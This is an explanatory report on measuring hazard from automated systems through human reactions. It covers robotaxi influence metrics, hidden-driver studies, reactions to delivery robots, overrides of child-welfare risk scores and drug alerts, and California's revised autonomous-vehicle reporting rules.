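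The party that initiates a conflict isn't always at fault. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that brakes abruptly for a child and is then hit from behind. The car initiated the conflict with the driver behind, but a good human driver would have braked too. Counting the reaction of the driver behind as evidence against the software would penalise it for protecting the child.

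The initiator may also be some distance from the person who reacts. In another of their examples, a blue car enters a junction aggressively, a yellow car slows down for it, and a red car behind the yellow one has to slow down too. If the blue car is a robotaxi, then the robotaxi caused both reactions, although the red car's driver may never have seen it. An analyst who looked only at the vehicle nearest the red car would blame the yellow car for making it slow down.

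A driver who brakes a second after a robotaxi moves may be braking for a red light, so the timing alone does not show that he was reacting to the robotaxi. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) points out that two vehicles can be close together without affecting each other. It describes two counterfactual tests for influence, which examine how a driver's behaviour would differ if the other vehicle moved differently or were not there.

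### Braking that one car imposes on another

A simple version of the test comes from traffic simulation. MOBIL is a rule that simulated drivers use to decide whether to change lanes. According to *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008), the name stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes." Before a simulated car changes lanes, the program calculates how hard the driver behind it in the new lane would have to brake. If the braking would exceed a safe limit, the car stays in its lane.

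In *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010), a lane change must also be worthwhile. The program adds up the changes in acceleration that the move would cause, counting the lane-changer's own gain in full and multiplying the gains and losses of the old and new followers by a "politeness factor". The car changes lanes only if the total exceeds a threshold. With a politeness factor of zero, the followers' losses don't count, although the safe limit on braking still applies.

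Suppose the new follower would have braked at 1 m/s² anyway because of a queue ahead, but brakes at 3 m/s² once a robotaxi has moved in. The safe limit applies to the full 3 m/s², because that determines how close the follower is to running out of braking power. The politeness calculation uses only the 2 m/s² that the robotaxi caused.

MOBIL predicts braking with a formula for a standard driver. An analyst with recordings of real traffic could compare the prediction with how hard the following driver braked. If drivers regularly brake harder than predicted behind robotaxis, but not behind human drivers who merge in the same way, distrust is a likely reason.

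### Choosing what to compare with

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, extended the idea from braking to inconvenience in general. They were designing software that plans a car's movements, and they were concerned that cars planned only for their own safety and speed would learn to cut people off. They therefore added a penalty for making another driver worse off:

courtesy cost = max(0, the driver's cost − the driver's lowest possible cost in the alternative)

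The driver's cost combines safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a destination. The maximum keeps the penalty from being negative, so the car gets no credit for making someone better off. The paper justifies this with the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The formula requires an alternative to what the robot car did, and Sun and colleagues try three: the car isn't there, it does whatever would help the human driver most, or it carries on as it was. When the robot car merges in front of someone or turns left across their path, all three give the same answer, because in each the human would have driven on undisturbed.

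They give different answers when a human wants to turn right into a road and a robot car is approaching on it from the left. To simplify, let the human's inconvenience be the number of seconds he waits, and suppose he waits 4 seconds for the robot car to pass.

- If the robot car were absent, he could turn at once, so the courtesy cost is 4 − 0 = 4.
- If the robot car gave way to help him, he could also turn at once, so the cost is again 4.
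- If the robot car kept its speed, as it was already doing, he would have waited 4 seconds anyway. The cost is 4 − 4 = 0.

In the paper's simulations, the robot car gave way under the first two comparisons and went first under the last.

Of these alternatives, the best comparison for measuring hazard is a careful human driver in the same position, though it isn't perfect. With this comparison, we don't count the ordinary give and take of traffic as hazard. If we compared the robotaxi with an absent car, we would count it as an imposition when someone waits for a robotaxi that has right of way. We would also miss the hazard from a robotaxi that has been speeding towards the junction all along if we compared it with a car that carries on as before.

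Courtesy costs also arise between human drivers. When Sun and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of real traffic, it predicted how people drove significantly better with the courtesy term included. Some of the adjustments people make around robotaxis therefore also occur in ordinary traffic, and an analyst should subtract these before blaming the software.

### Predicting drivers with and without the other car

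Researchers can train a model on recordings of driving instead of choosing a formula for how people drive. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) used the equivalent of 18 years of continuous driving to train a neural network that predicts where a vehicle will go over the next 15 seconds. The network also received the path that another vehicle was about to take in 95% of the training examples, but not in the rest, so it learned to predict with and without that information. Including the other vehicle's path reduced the average error by about 10%.

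The difference between the two predictions measures influence. Suppose the model gives a driver a 2% chance of braking hard, but a 60% chance once it receives the path of a robotaxi about to cut in. If he does brake hard, the robotaxi's path has made his reaction 30 times as likely. Tolstaya and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio, here about 3.4. When they don't know what the driver will do, they calculate how much the predicted probabilities of all his possible paths change, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

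Most influence in traffic is harmless. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied the method to Waymo's recordings. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73% of vehicle pairs in a set of scenes selected for interaction, but also for 48% of pairs in the standard set. A high score can help an analyst find encounters worth watching, but it is weak evidence of danger.

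The method misses dangerous behaviour that is predictable. It measures influence as surprise, so it finds hardly any influence from a vehicle that does what the model expects. If robotaxis cut in at a particular junction every day, a model trained on those recordings will expect drivers there to brake whether or not it is given the robotaxi's path. The score will be low even though the robotaxis cause the braking.

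Testing whether a robotaxi's path improves the prediction of another car's path can also find influence where there is none. If a robotaxi and the car beside it both slow down for a light that the model doesn't account for, the robotaxi's path will improve the prediction for the other car, although neither car affected the other. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses a better test of causation. It predicts other road users' paths with and without the automated car and measures the distance between the two predictions. However, the prediction without the automated car is still a guess based on other traffic, and it is least reliable for rare situations, which include most near-collisions.

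### Counting the options a person has left

George and colleagues calculate what a person could have done, rather than predict what the person would have done. Their measure, feasible action-space reduction, is the share of someone's safe options that another road user's movement takes away. They compare this movement with an expected one, which might be to stay put, keep going or follow a traffic rule.

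They first tried it in a simulated grid, where on each turn a vehicle can stay still or move up to four squares in any of four directions. In one case, two vehicles share a lane. If the first stays still, as expected, the second has six moves that avoid a collision. If the first moves one square towards the second, the second has five. The first has taken away (6 − 5)/6 of the second's options, a score of about 0.17. If the first instead moves one square away, the second has seven safe moves and the score is −0.17, which they call courteous. A score of 1 means no safe move is left.

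In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extended the measure to realistic movement, such as a robot making a U-turn across a pedestrian's path. They simulated the different directions and rates at which the pedestrian could accelerate and measured how much of that range avoided a collision.

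The score is especially useful for measuring hazard because it doesn't depend on whether the person reacts, so an analyst can use it to check reactions. If a driver swerves hard when the robotaxi has taken away almost none of his options, he is probably correcting his own mistake or keeping clear of a car he distrusts. A pedestrian who loses most of her options but keeps walking at the same pace may not have noticed the danger, and a count of reactions would miss it.

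The result depends heavily on the expected movement, because a vehicle that moves as expected scores zero by definition. If the analyst expects every vehicle to keep its speed and direction, a robotaxi that drives straight at someone on a pedestrian crossing scores zero. The authors suggest basing the expected movement on models of how people and vehicles make room for each other. The basic measure also treats emergency stops and gentle stops as equally good options, although an analyst can exclude options that end in a near-collision.

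The measure can also miss the combined effect of several vehicles. If two robotaxis block a cyclist's only way out, each scores zero, because the other would have blocked it anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups of road users. The extension matters for operators of large fleets, whose cars often meet at the same junction.

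### Disturbance to pedestrians

Designers of delivery and service robots want them to stay out of people's way, so they too need to measure how much a robot changes what people do. The survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) describes two simple measures of disturbance. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to a person's destination divided by the distance she walks, and path irregularity is the amount of unnecessary turning. A pedestrian who walks 33 metres to reach a door 30 metres away has a path efficiency of 0.91. But she may have walked round a puddle, so the number means little without a comparison.

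*Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) runs the same simulation twice, once with pedestrians who respond to the robot and once with the robot having no effect on them. The difference between each pedestrian's two paths is the deviation that the robot caused. The paper measures this deviation with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other from start to finish, without either turning back.

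The comparison is exact, which is impossible on a real pavement, but its realism depends on how the simulated pedestrians behave. Many such simulations use the social force model, in which people move as if nearby people and obstacles were pushing them away. A measure called social work adds up these forces. According to *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), it includes both the robot's push on each pedestrian within 5 metres and the forces on the robot. A robot hemmed in by a crowd could therefore score badly even if it stands still. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, includes social work per second among its ten measures but describes the choice of measures as an open research problem.

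### Cars with hidden drivers

These calculations cannot show whether people react to the absence of a driver. Testing that requires an experiment that keeps the driving the same and changes what people believe about the car. Researchers can hide the driver, add or remove a label, or tell participants different things about the technology. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test with 18 drivers that combined an apparently automated car with positive or negative information about how such cars behave.

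In the best-known design, the "ghost driver", a person drives while wearing a costume that looks like an empty car seat. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tried this on the Stanford University campus, using a car with fake sensors, labelled "Stanford Autonomous Car". They filmed 49 people at a pedestrian crossing and 18 at a roundabout, most of them cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 80% had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 87% believed it was driving itself.

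Only 2 of the 67 people clearly avoided passing in front of the car. Both did so on the second day, when the researchers had made the driving more aggressive and the car would start moving again after it stopped. This suggests the two were reacting at least partly to how the car moved. Others hesitated or slowed down when the car started moving again, and some said they were unsure what it would do.

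The experiment had no ordinary car for comparison, so we don't know how many people would have walked around the car if it had behaved the same way with a visible driver. The sample is also small. Two of 67 people avoided the car, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. If only 2% of encounters are hazardous, a false-alarm rate near 10% would produce far more reactions than the hazards do, and this study can't rule out a rate that high.

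Later studies also found that people crossed normally. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a hidden-driver test in everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others didn't notice anything unusual, but all of them crossed in front of the car. For *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and did include a normal car for comparison. People in groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people on their own did, but the reverse was true for the normal car. One likely explanation is that a driverless car gives a group something to talk about.

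In a larger British study, *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also hid the driver, and filmed 520 pedestrians as they met a car with one of three external displays or none. A display with a human face drew significantly more and longer glances than the others. But many pedestrians said they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross.

In these studies, believing that a car has no driver has a clearer effect on where people look than on where they walk. A system that counted turned heads or long stares as signs of danger would therefore count a lot of curiosity as danger. Swerves, sudden stops and detours are better evidence of hazard. However, the crossings involved slow traffic, and people may be more wary of a driverless car at 50 km/h.

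Curiosity can also make people less critical. Only one pedestrian at Stanford seemed upset when the car crept forward, and even that person said they reacted less strongly than they would have to a human driver, because self-driving cars were such an interesting concept. If people are more lenient towards a new machine than towards a person who drives the same way, novelty may lower the detection rate s as well as raise f.

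*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) points out another limitation of hidden-driver studies. The person in the costume drives like a person, so participants never encounter the behaviour of real driving software. Some simulator experiments do the reverse and tell participants that a person is driving when a program controls the car. But most of these programs replay a fixed movement and don't respond to the participant. The paper's own simulator study had people merge with a car that did respond to them, and compared these merges with merges between two human drivers.

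### Labelled and unlabelled cars

The clearest evidence that a label matters comes from a driving simulator study, *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*. Participants had to join a main road at T-junctions where other traffic had priority. The experimenters varied whether the automated cars were recognisable and whether they drove aggressively or defensively, then estimated each participant's critical gap, the smallest gap in traffic the participant would accept.

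When the automated cars were recognisable, participants left more room in front of the ones that drove aggressively than the ones that drove defensively. They made no such adjustment for the human-driven cars in the same traffic. When the automated cars were not recognisable, participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the aggressive ones than the defensive ones.

A label can make people's reactions more accurate. Participants who could identify the aggressive cars left more room for those cars in particular, while participants who couldn't identify them didn't know which cars to apply the lesson to. This complicates the distinction between reacting to a machine's conduct and reacting to a belief about it. A driver who keeps away from a robotaxi because the last three cut in front of him is reacting to a label, but the label is evidence of a real hazard. His reaction becomes a false alarm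 if the developer has since fixed the fault.

The size of a label's effect therefore depends on what people have already seen, so an experiment in a city where robotaxis drive well may not give the right correction for a city where they drive badly. Operators could also reduce the number of reactions by making their cars look ordinary, without changing how the cars drive.

### People who expect the machine to stop

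Some people take more risks around a machine because they expect it to give way. Large and colleagues review earlier hidden-driver studies, mostly from North America, in which pedestrians harassed the car or played with it to test its sensors. In another study they cite, people felt less safe and some chose to cross behind the vehicle. The same belief about a car can make one person bolder and another more cautious, so an average over both may show no effect.

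Simulator results on whether people drive more boldly around automated cars are mixed. In the *GATEway Project*, a simulator trial by the British transport research company TRL, participants at a junction pulled into smaller gaps when the traffic contained more automated vehicles. However, the gaps they accepted in front of automated and human-driven cars did not differ significantly. If participants had been exploiting the automated cars' caution, we would expect them to accept smaller gaps in front of those cars. They may instead have been responding to a feature of the traffic as a whole, such as the spacing between vehicles.

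Pedestrians' boldness around robotaxis can mislead an analyst in two ways. First, when a teenager jumps in front of a robotaxi to see whether it stops, an analyst who ignores who initiated the encounter will count the near-collision against the car. Short times to collision in these encounters are a sign of how much people trust the car's brakes. Second, pedestrians who used to wait at the kerb now walk out, so the number of defensive reactions falls, even though a person is now less likely to have already stepped back if the robotaxi fails to see them.

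### Does novelty wear off?

Reactions that come from curiosity or unfamiliarity should fade as people get used to a machine, while reactions to its conduct should continue as long as the conduct does. The experiments above can't show how quickly the first kind fades, because none of them followed the same people over months. Rothenbücher and colleagues, for example, ran theirs on three days within a 19-day period.

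If the false-alarm rate for System A in the first section fell from 3% to 1% as people got used to the system, the operator could report 43% fewer defensive reactions even though the system was as hazardous as before.

A partial remedy is to compare reactions in the same month in two districts where robotaxis run the same software, one where they are new and one where they have operated for years. A difference would be partly due to familiarity, though the streets and the people differ too. Familiarity would be a more convincing explanation if the gap closed over the following months.

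### Making way for delivery robots

Delivery robots give some indication of how people react to a machine once the novelty has worn off. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed Starship robots, which are knee-high, six-wheeled and weigh about 35 kg. They recorded about 12 hours of video in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton, and made further observations in Tallinn, Estonia.

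Most people paid the robots little attention, but they still made room for them. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A restaurant worker pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot through, told it to hurry up, and nudged it with his foot when it slowed down. The researchers describe such people as granting the robots passage, and stress that accommodating a robot doesn't mean accepting it.

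These adjustments are often so small that a study of help or vandalism would miss them. They may not indicate a hazard, since people also go into single file for a pram, and a worker pulls in his trolley for a pedestrian. To separate courtesy from danger, we need to know how often people make the same adjustment for a person or object of similar size and speed. The videos show in detail how people make way, but they don't include that comparison.

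Timing is another clue to whether people are reacting to what the robot did. The window cleaner saw the robot coming and had time to choose what to do. In a different recording, a pedestrian was walking behind a robot when it braked sharply for no visible reason, and she had to stop abruptly and throw out an arm to keep her balance. The robot started this conflict, and she would have had nothing to avoid if it had kept moving. The researchers saw and experienced many unexpected movements of this kind. Counting the cleaner's step aside and the pedestrian's near-trip equally would mix courtesy with real hazard.

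People who move out of a robot's way early and without hurry may still be acting out of caution rather than courtesy. Someone who has nearly tripped over one robot, for example, may keep well away from the next. Asking people why they moved can help distinguish the two, if they noticed themselves moving.

People also help robots for reasons unrelated to safety. Pelikan and colleagues saw a passer-by interrupt a walk to press the button at a crossing for a robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites a study in Tallinn in which passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. The researchers attributed this partly to the robots' cute appearance. Such rescues may be good evidence that a robot can't cope with snow, but they are weak evidence that it endangers anyone. A less cute robot that got stuck just as often might also be rescued less.

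People's reactions also depend on the place and time of day. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork in which fast-walking pedestrians in a business district, often looking at their phones, came upon knee-high delivery robots and had to stop abruptly, with some near-collisions. Elsewhere, families, cyclists and older people were more curious, and some playfully blocked the robots' way. An office worker who ignored a robot in the midday rush might pat it on the way back from lunch. An operator that moved its robots from the business district to a quieter neighbourhood might see fewer abrupt stops and more playful blocking without having changed the robots.

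## When people override a system, was the system wrong?

An override is easier to check than a swerve because the system's recommendation and the person's decision are usually both on file, and sometimes the outcome is too. Researchers checking these records have found that people can be more likely to reject wrong recommendations than right ones, at least when they have their own information about the case. But people also reject many recommendations that are correct, or that don't settle the decision they have to make. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is often wrong.

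### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a software fault showed staff some wrong risk scores. Researchers couldn't ethically do this on purpose, since it would mean giving staff false information about children who may be in danger.

The county introduced its scoring tool in August 2016 to help the screeners who handle the calls. For each child in a call, one statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. The tool converts these probabilities to scores and displays only the highest score across all the children and both models. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval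 to close it.

The fault was mainly in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some facts about a family, so the models might score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data. Most were equal or close, but some differed enough to change whether a case carried the mandatory label. The researchers left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those.

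| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners did not follow the scores blindly. Among cases with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated those whose risk had been underestimated about twice as often as the others. They were also just as likely to investigate a case that should have been marked for mandatory investigation when its displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

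The difference for mandatory labels is smaller. Screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so wrong labels were about 1.3 times as common among the overridden labels as among all mandatory labels. If 10% of mandatory labels had been wrong, about 13% of the overridden ones would have been. An override was therefore only slight evidence that the label was wrong.

### Second opinions from the same records

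The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records directly, including the facts that the tool had wrongly counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped.

A screener could correct a wrong score without suspecting it was wrong. If she ignored the score and judged the case from the call and the records, she would still disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. Her disagreements can help measure the tool's errors whether she noticed a mistake or simply formed her own opinion, as long as that opinion didn't depend on the faulty queries.

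Screeners still gave the scores some weight. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow. But among cases whose recalculated score was in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners compensated for scores that were too low much more than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured this in 14,475 calls, adjusting for the allegations, the family, the supervisor and the month. Among calls with the same displayed score, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, and about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

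One likely reason is that screeners would rather investigate needlessly than leave a child in danger. Cheng and Chouldechova also cite laboratory evidence that people move their predictions towards a machine's advice, which would make a high score harder to dismiss. A score that is too low may also be easier to recognise as wrong, because a screener who opens the records can see, for example, three earlier reports that the tool missed, while a score that is too high may offer no such obvious clue.

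The tool's errors therefore had at least two detection rates, one for underestimates and one for overestimates. If a software update had replaced underestimates with the same number of overestimates, screeners would have corrected fewer errors, and the tool might have appeared to improve.

### Was the recalculated score correct?

The recalculated score was the prediction that the models would have made with the right inputs, and such a prediction can still be wrong about a child. Some inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, such as when investigators later identified a different suspected perpetrator. Part of the difference between the two scores therefore reflects information that no screener could have had during the call.

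De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't assume the recalculated score is correct. When the county investigates, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case for services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests screeners were often right to investigate despite the displayed score.

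The check covers only families the county visited, so it can't show how many children screeners wrongly left uninvestigated. The social workers may also have weighed the same family history that the models use, in which case their agreement with the recalculated scores is not fully independent.

### A fault that lasted two and a half years

The county did not fix the fault until February 2019, although there had been signs of it in the screeners' decisions all along. An analyst who knew only that screeners overrode a third of mandatory labels would have had little reason for alarm, because there was no record of how often they would override correct labels.

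The decisions followed the displayed score more closely after the repair. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data on black and white children, with the same adjustments for the details of the case, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.6 percentage points while the fault was active and by 1.9 after the repair. Staff and procedures may also have changed between the two periods, so the repair may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is what we would expect if screeners' own judgements agreed better with accurate scores than with faulty ones.

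Cheng and Chouldechova mainly studied whether experience matters. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked without the tool, with 16 junior screeners, who started after its introduction, and 49 temporary staff. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners. An extra point raised their chance of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

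Junior screeners showed no sign of being worse at correcting the fault. In cases without a mandatory label, an underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points among senior and temporary staff and by 15 among junior staff. This is some reassurance that people trained alongside a tool can still challenge it, although these junior screeners could also read the underlying records. The study examined patterns in decisions, not their quality, so it doesn't show which group protected children better.

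The fault also created a misleading racial difference. Among calls with the same displayed score, screeners investigated those about black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. The gap fell to 0.2 points when the researchers accounted for whether the displayed score was too low, correct or too high. Scores for white children were more often too high. Someone who looked only at how often screeners departed from the scores might have blamed the screeners for a difference that came largely from the software.

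### Why caseworkers in Colorado disagreed with a score

The Allegheny studies infer what screeners were thinking from their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from a different tool, also on a scale from 1 to 20. These teams first discussed the family's history and the new report, and looked at the score only after reaching an initial decision.

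Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the scale, which one caseworker called "useless." When a score differed from their judgment, they usually looked for a reason it might be wrong and kept their decision. The researchers found no principled resistance to the tool, so a general distrust of machines doesn't explain why the teams so rarely followed it.

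Many of the caseworkers' reasons involved information the tool didn't have. It used past child welfare and public benefits records but not the new report, so its score could not reflect a recent divorce or injury. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. In four other cases, caseworkers said they closed the report because the family was already in contact with social workers or had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

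Such decisions can be right even when the score is accurate. The score predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home within two years, while the team had to decide whether to open an investigation now. Even at the top score of 20, the predicted chance of placement was 35%. If a team closes 100 cases with that score and 65 of the children stay at home, the prediction was accurate, although the team overrode the score every time.

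Asking people why they disagree is useful, but their explanations need checking. Several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. The tool didn't use parents' criminal records, although the teams had them on hand. An analyst who accepted the explanations without checking them would have recorded a fault that the tool didn't have.

The findings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The order of the meetings may also matter, since people who have just agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it. In Allegheny County, where screeners saw the score before making their recommendation, decisions clearly tracked the score, while in Douglas County the researchers found no significant relationship between the two.

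### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with an alert when an order might be dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts.

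Whether those overrides are justified varies greatly with the type of alert. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about half of the overrides appropriate. Two types of alert show how little the override rate can reveal:

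| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

The override rates were almost identical, but doctors were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off the alerts with the highest override rates could remove some of its most useful warnings.

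Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) also looked for harm to patients, in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*. Two reviewers independently assessed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. There were 2.7 adverse drug events, potential or actual, per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, less than a fifth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of the adverse events.

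Overriding a good drug alert removes a protection, so the reaction can create the danger, whereas a swerve around a robotaxi usually protects someone. Needless alerts contribute to such overrides through alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that don't matter.

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 800 are needless and 200 are useful. Attentive doctors might override 95% of the needless alerts and 10% of the useful ones. Doctors with alert fatigue might override 95% of everything without reading it. If the hospital then removes half of the needless alerts, the results are:

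| | Attentive doctors | Doctors with alert fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden before the change | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Alerts overridden after the change | 400 of 600 (67%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| Useful alerts overridden, before and after | 20 | 190 |

The attentive doctors' override rate falls because the software has improved, but the other doctors' rate stays the same because they are equally likely to override good and bad alerts. In the reaction-rate equation, their detection rate s and false-alarm rate f are both 95%, so their override rate contains no information about the alerts. Doctors might start reading alerts again after the software improves, but that could take months.

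Studies of overrides also miss cases where the system failed to warn a doctor and cases where a doctor accepted its bad advice, because neither produces an override.

### Why California stopped collecting disengagements

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Many were overrides, in which a test driver took control from the software. For cars with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* mainly required reports when a failure of the technology was detected or when the driver had to take immediate control for safe operation.

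Whether safety required the driver to take over depends on what would have happened otherwise. When a driver brakes because a pedestrian seems about to step off the kerb, the software might have stopped the car in time. One company could report the takeover, while another could conclude that the car would have stopped in time and not report it.

Even companies that applied the rule in the same way could have very different counts. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 20 times in 10,000 miles, preventing 2 collisions. Another tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can, and they take over 3 times in the same distance, preventing 3 collisions. The second company has the more dangerous software but reports far fewer takeovers. The counts would be even harder to compare if one company tested in a busy city centre and the other on quiet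 suburban roads.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ended the requirement in new regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance, because drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The companies had made this argument and opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting.

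The companies had an interest in publishing fewer unflattering numbers, but their argument was sound. Routine takeovers are reactions without a hazard, so they raise the false-alarm rate. The department also says the companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the old rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Given this discrepancy, it would be unsurprising if the companies also differed on what to report.

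### What the new reports count

Three reports replace the old one. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which companies must file them:

| Report | What it counts | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because the system has malfunctioned | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if the car relies on a person to take over |
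| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Braking events | The automated system brakes hard | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

Companies must also report their mileage, which is needed to turn these counts into rates. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so there is still too little data to say much about trends.

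California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction, including degraded performance, that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The report on system failures still depends on a takeover, but it leaves out takeovers that are merely precautionary. This should reduce false alarms, though it may also remove some real warnings. Suppose the software misjudges a cyclist's path while all its parts work as designed, and the test driver takes over. The old rule covered this if safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether the misjudgment was a malfunction. It might count as degraded performance, but two companies could reasonably disagree.

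Immobilisations leave less room for judgement. For test vehicles, the report records how many minutes passed before a person drove the car away and how it was moved, for example by a remote driver, a first responder or a tow truck. It also records whether the car was on rail tracks, interfered with an emergency scene or blocked an emergency vehicle. These details help distinguish a brief delay from a case where other people had to deal with the car.

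The braking reports could easily be misread, because they count the automated system's own braking. They do not count braking by the test driver or by other road users. A company must report an event if all of the following are true:

- The car is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h).
- It decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
- Braking reduces its speed by at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h).

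Hard braking by a robotaxi may prevent a crash when a driver cuts in front of it, but braking hard for a plastic bag creates a hazard for whoever is behind. The department raised its original threshold because it feared that counting too many harmless or sensible manoeuvres would mislead the public. It also limited the reports to faster roads, where it considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. That leaves out hard braking on many city streets, where robotaxis often meet pedestrians and cyclists.

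The reports give the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it, which is enough for an analyst to start separating necessary braking from needless braking. The analyst can calculate the required deceleration from the distance and closing speed. A car closing at 10 m/s on an object 10 metres ahead needs to brake at 5 m/s². If the object is 40 metres ahead, 1.25 m/s² is enough, so braking at 6 m/s² would need another explanation, such as the object itself slowing down. Events where the system recognised no object are the clearest candidates for needless braking.

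Analysts will still have to guess at many causes. The department can ask companies for more information, but it dropped a proposal that they describe what led to each event, because this would have required a lot of manual work. Companies also don't have to report whether the driver behind had to brake or swerve, which would be the best evidence that the robotaxi had put someone else at risk.

All three reports can miss a car that makes a mistake and keeps driving. The department later barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways after incidents in which they drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A driverless car that enters a construction zone without braking hard or getting stuck would not appear in the braking or immobilisation reports, and it has no test driver to take over.

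### When an override rate tracks error

The reaction-rate equation can be rearranged to show how much an override rate responds to errors. If h is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

override rate = f + h × (s − f)

The difference s − f is how much more often people override wrong recommendations than correct ones. If it is zero, as with the fatigued doctors, the override rate doesn't depend on h.

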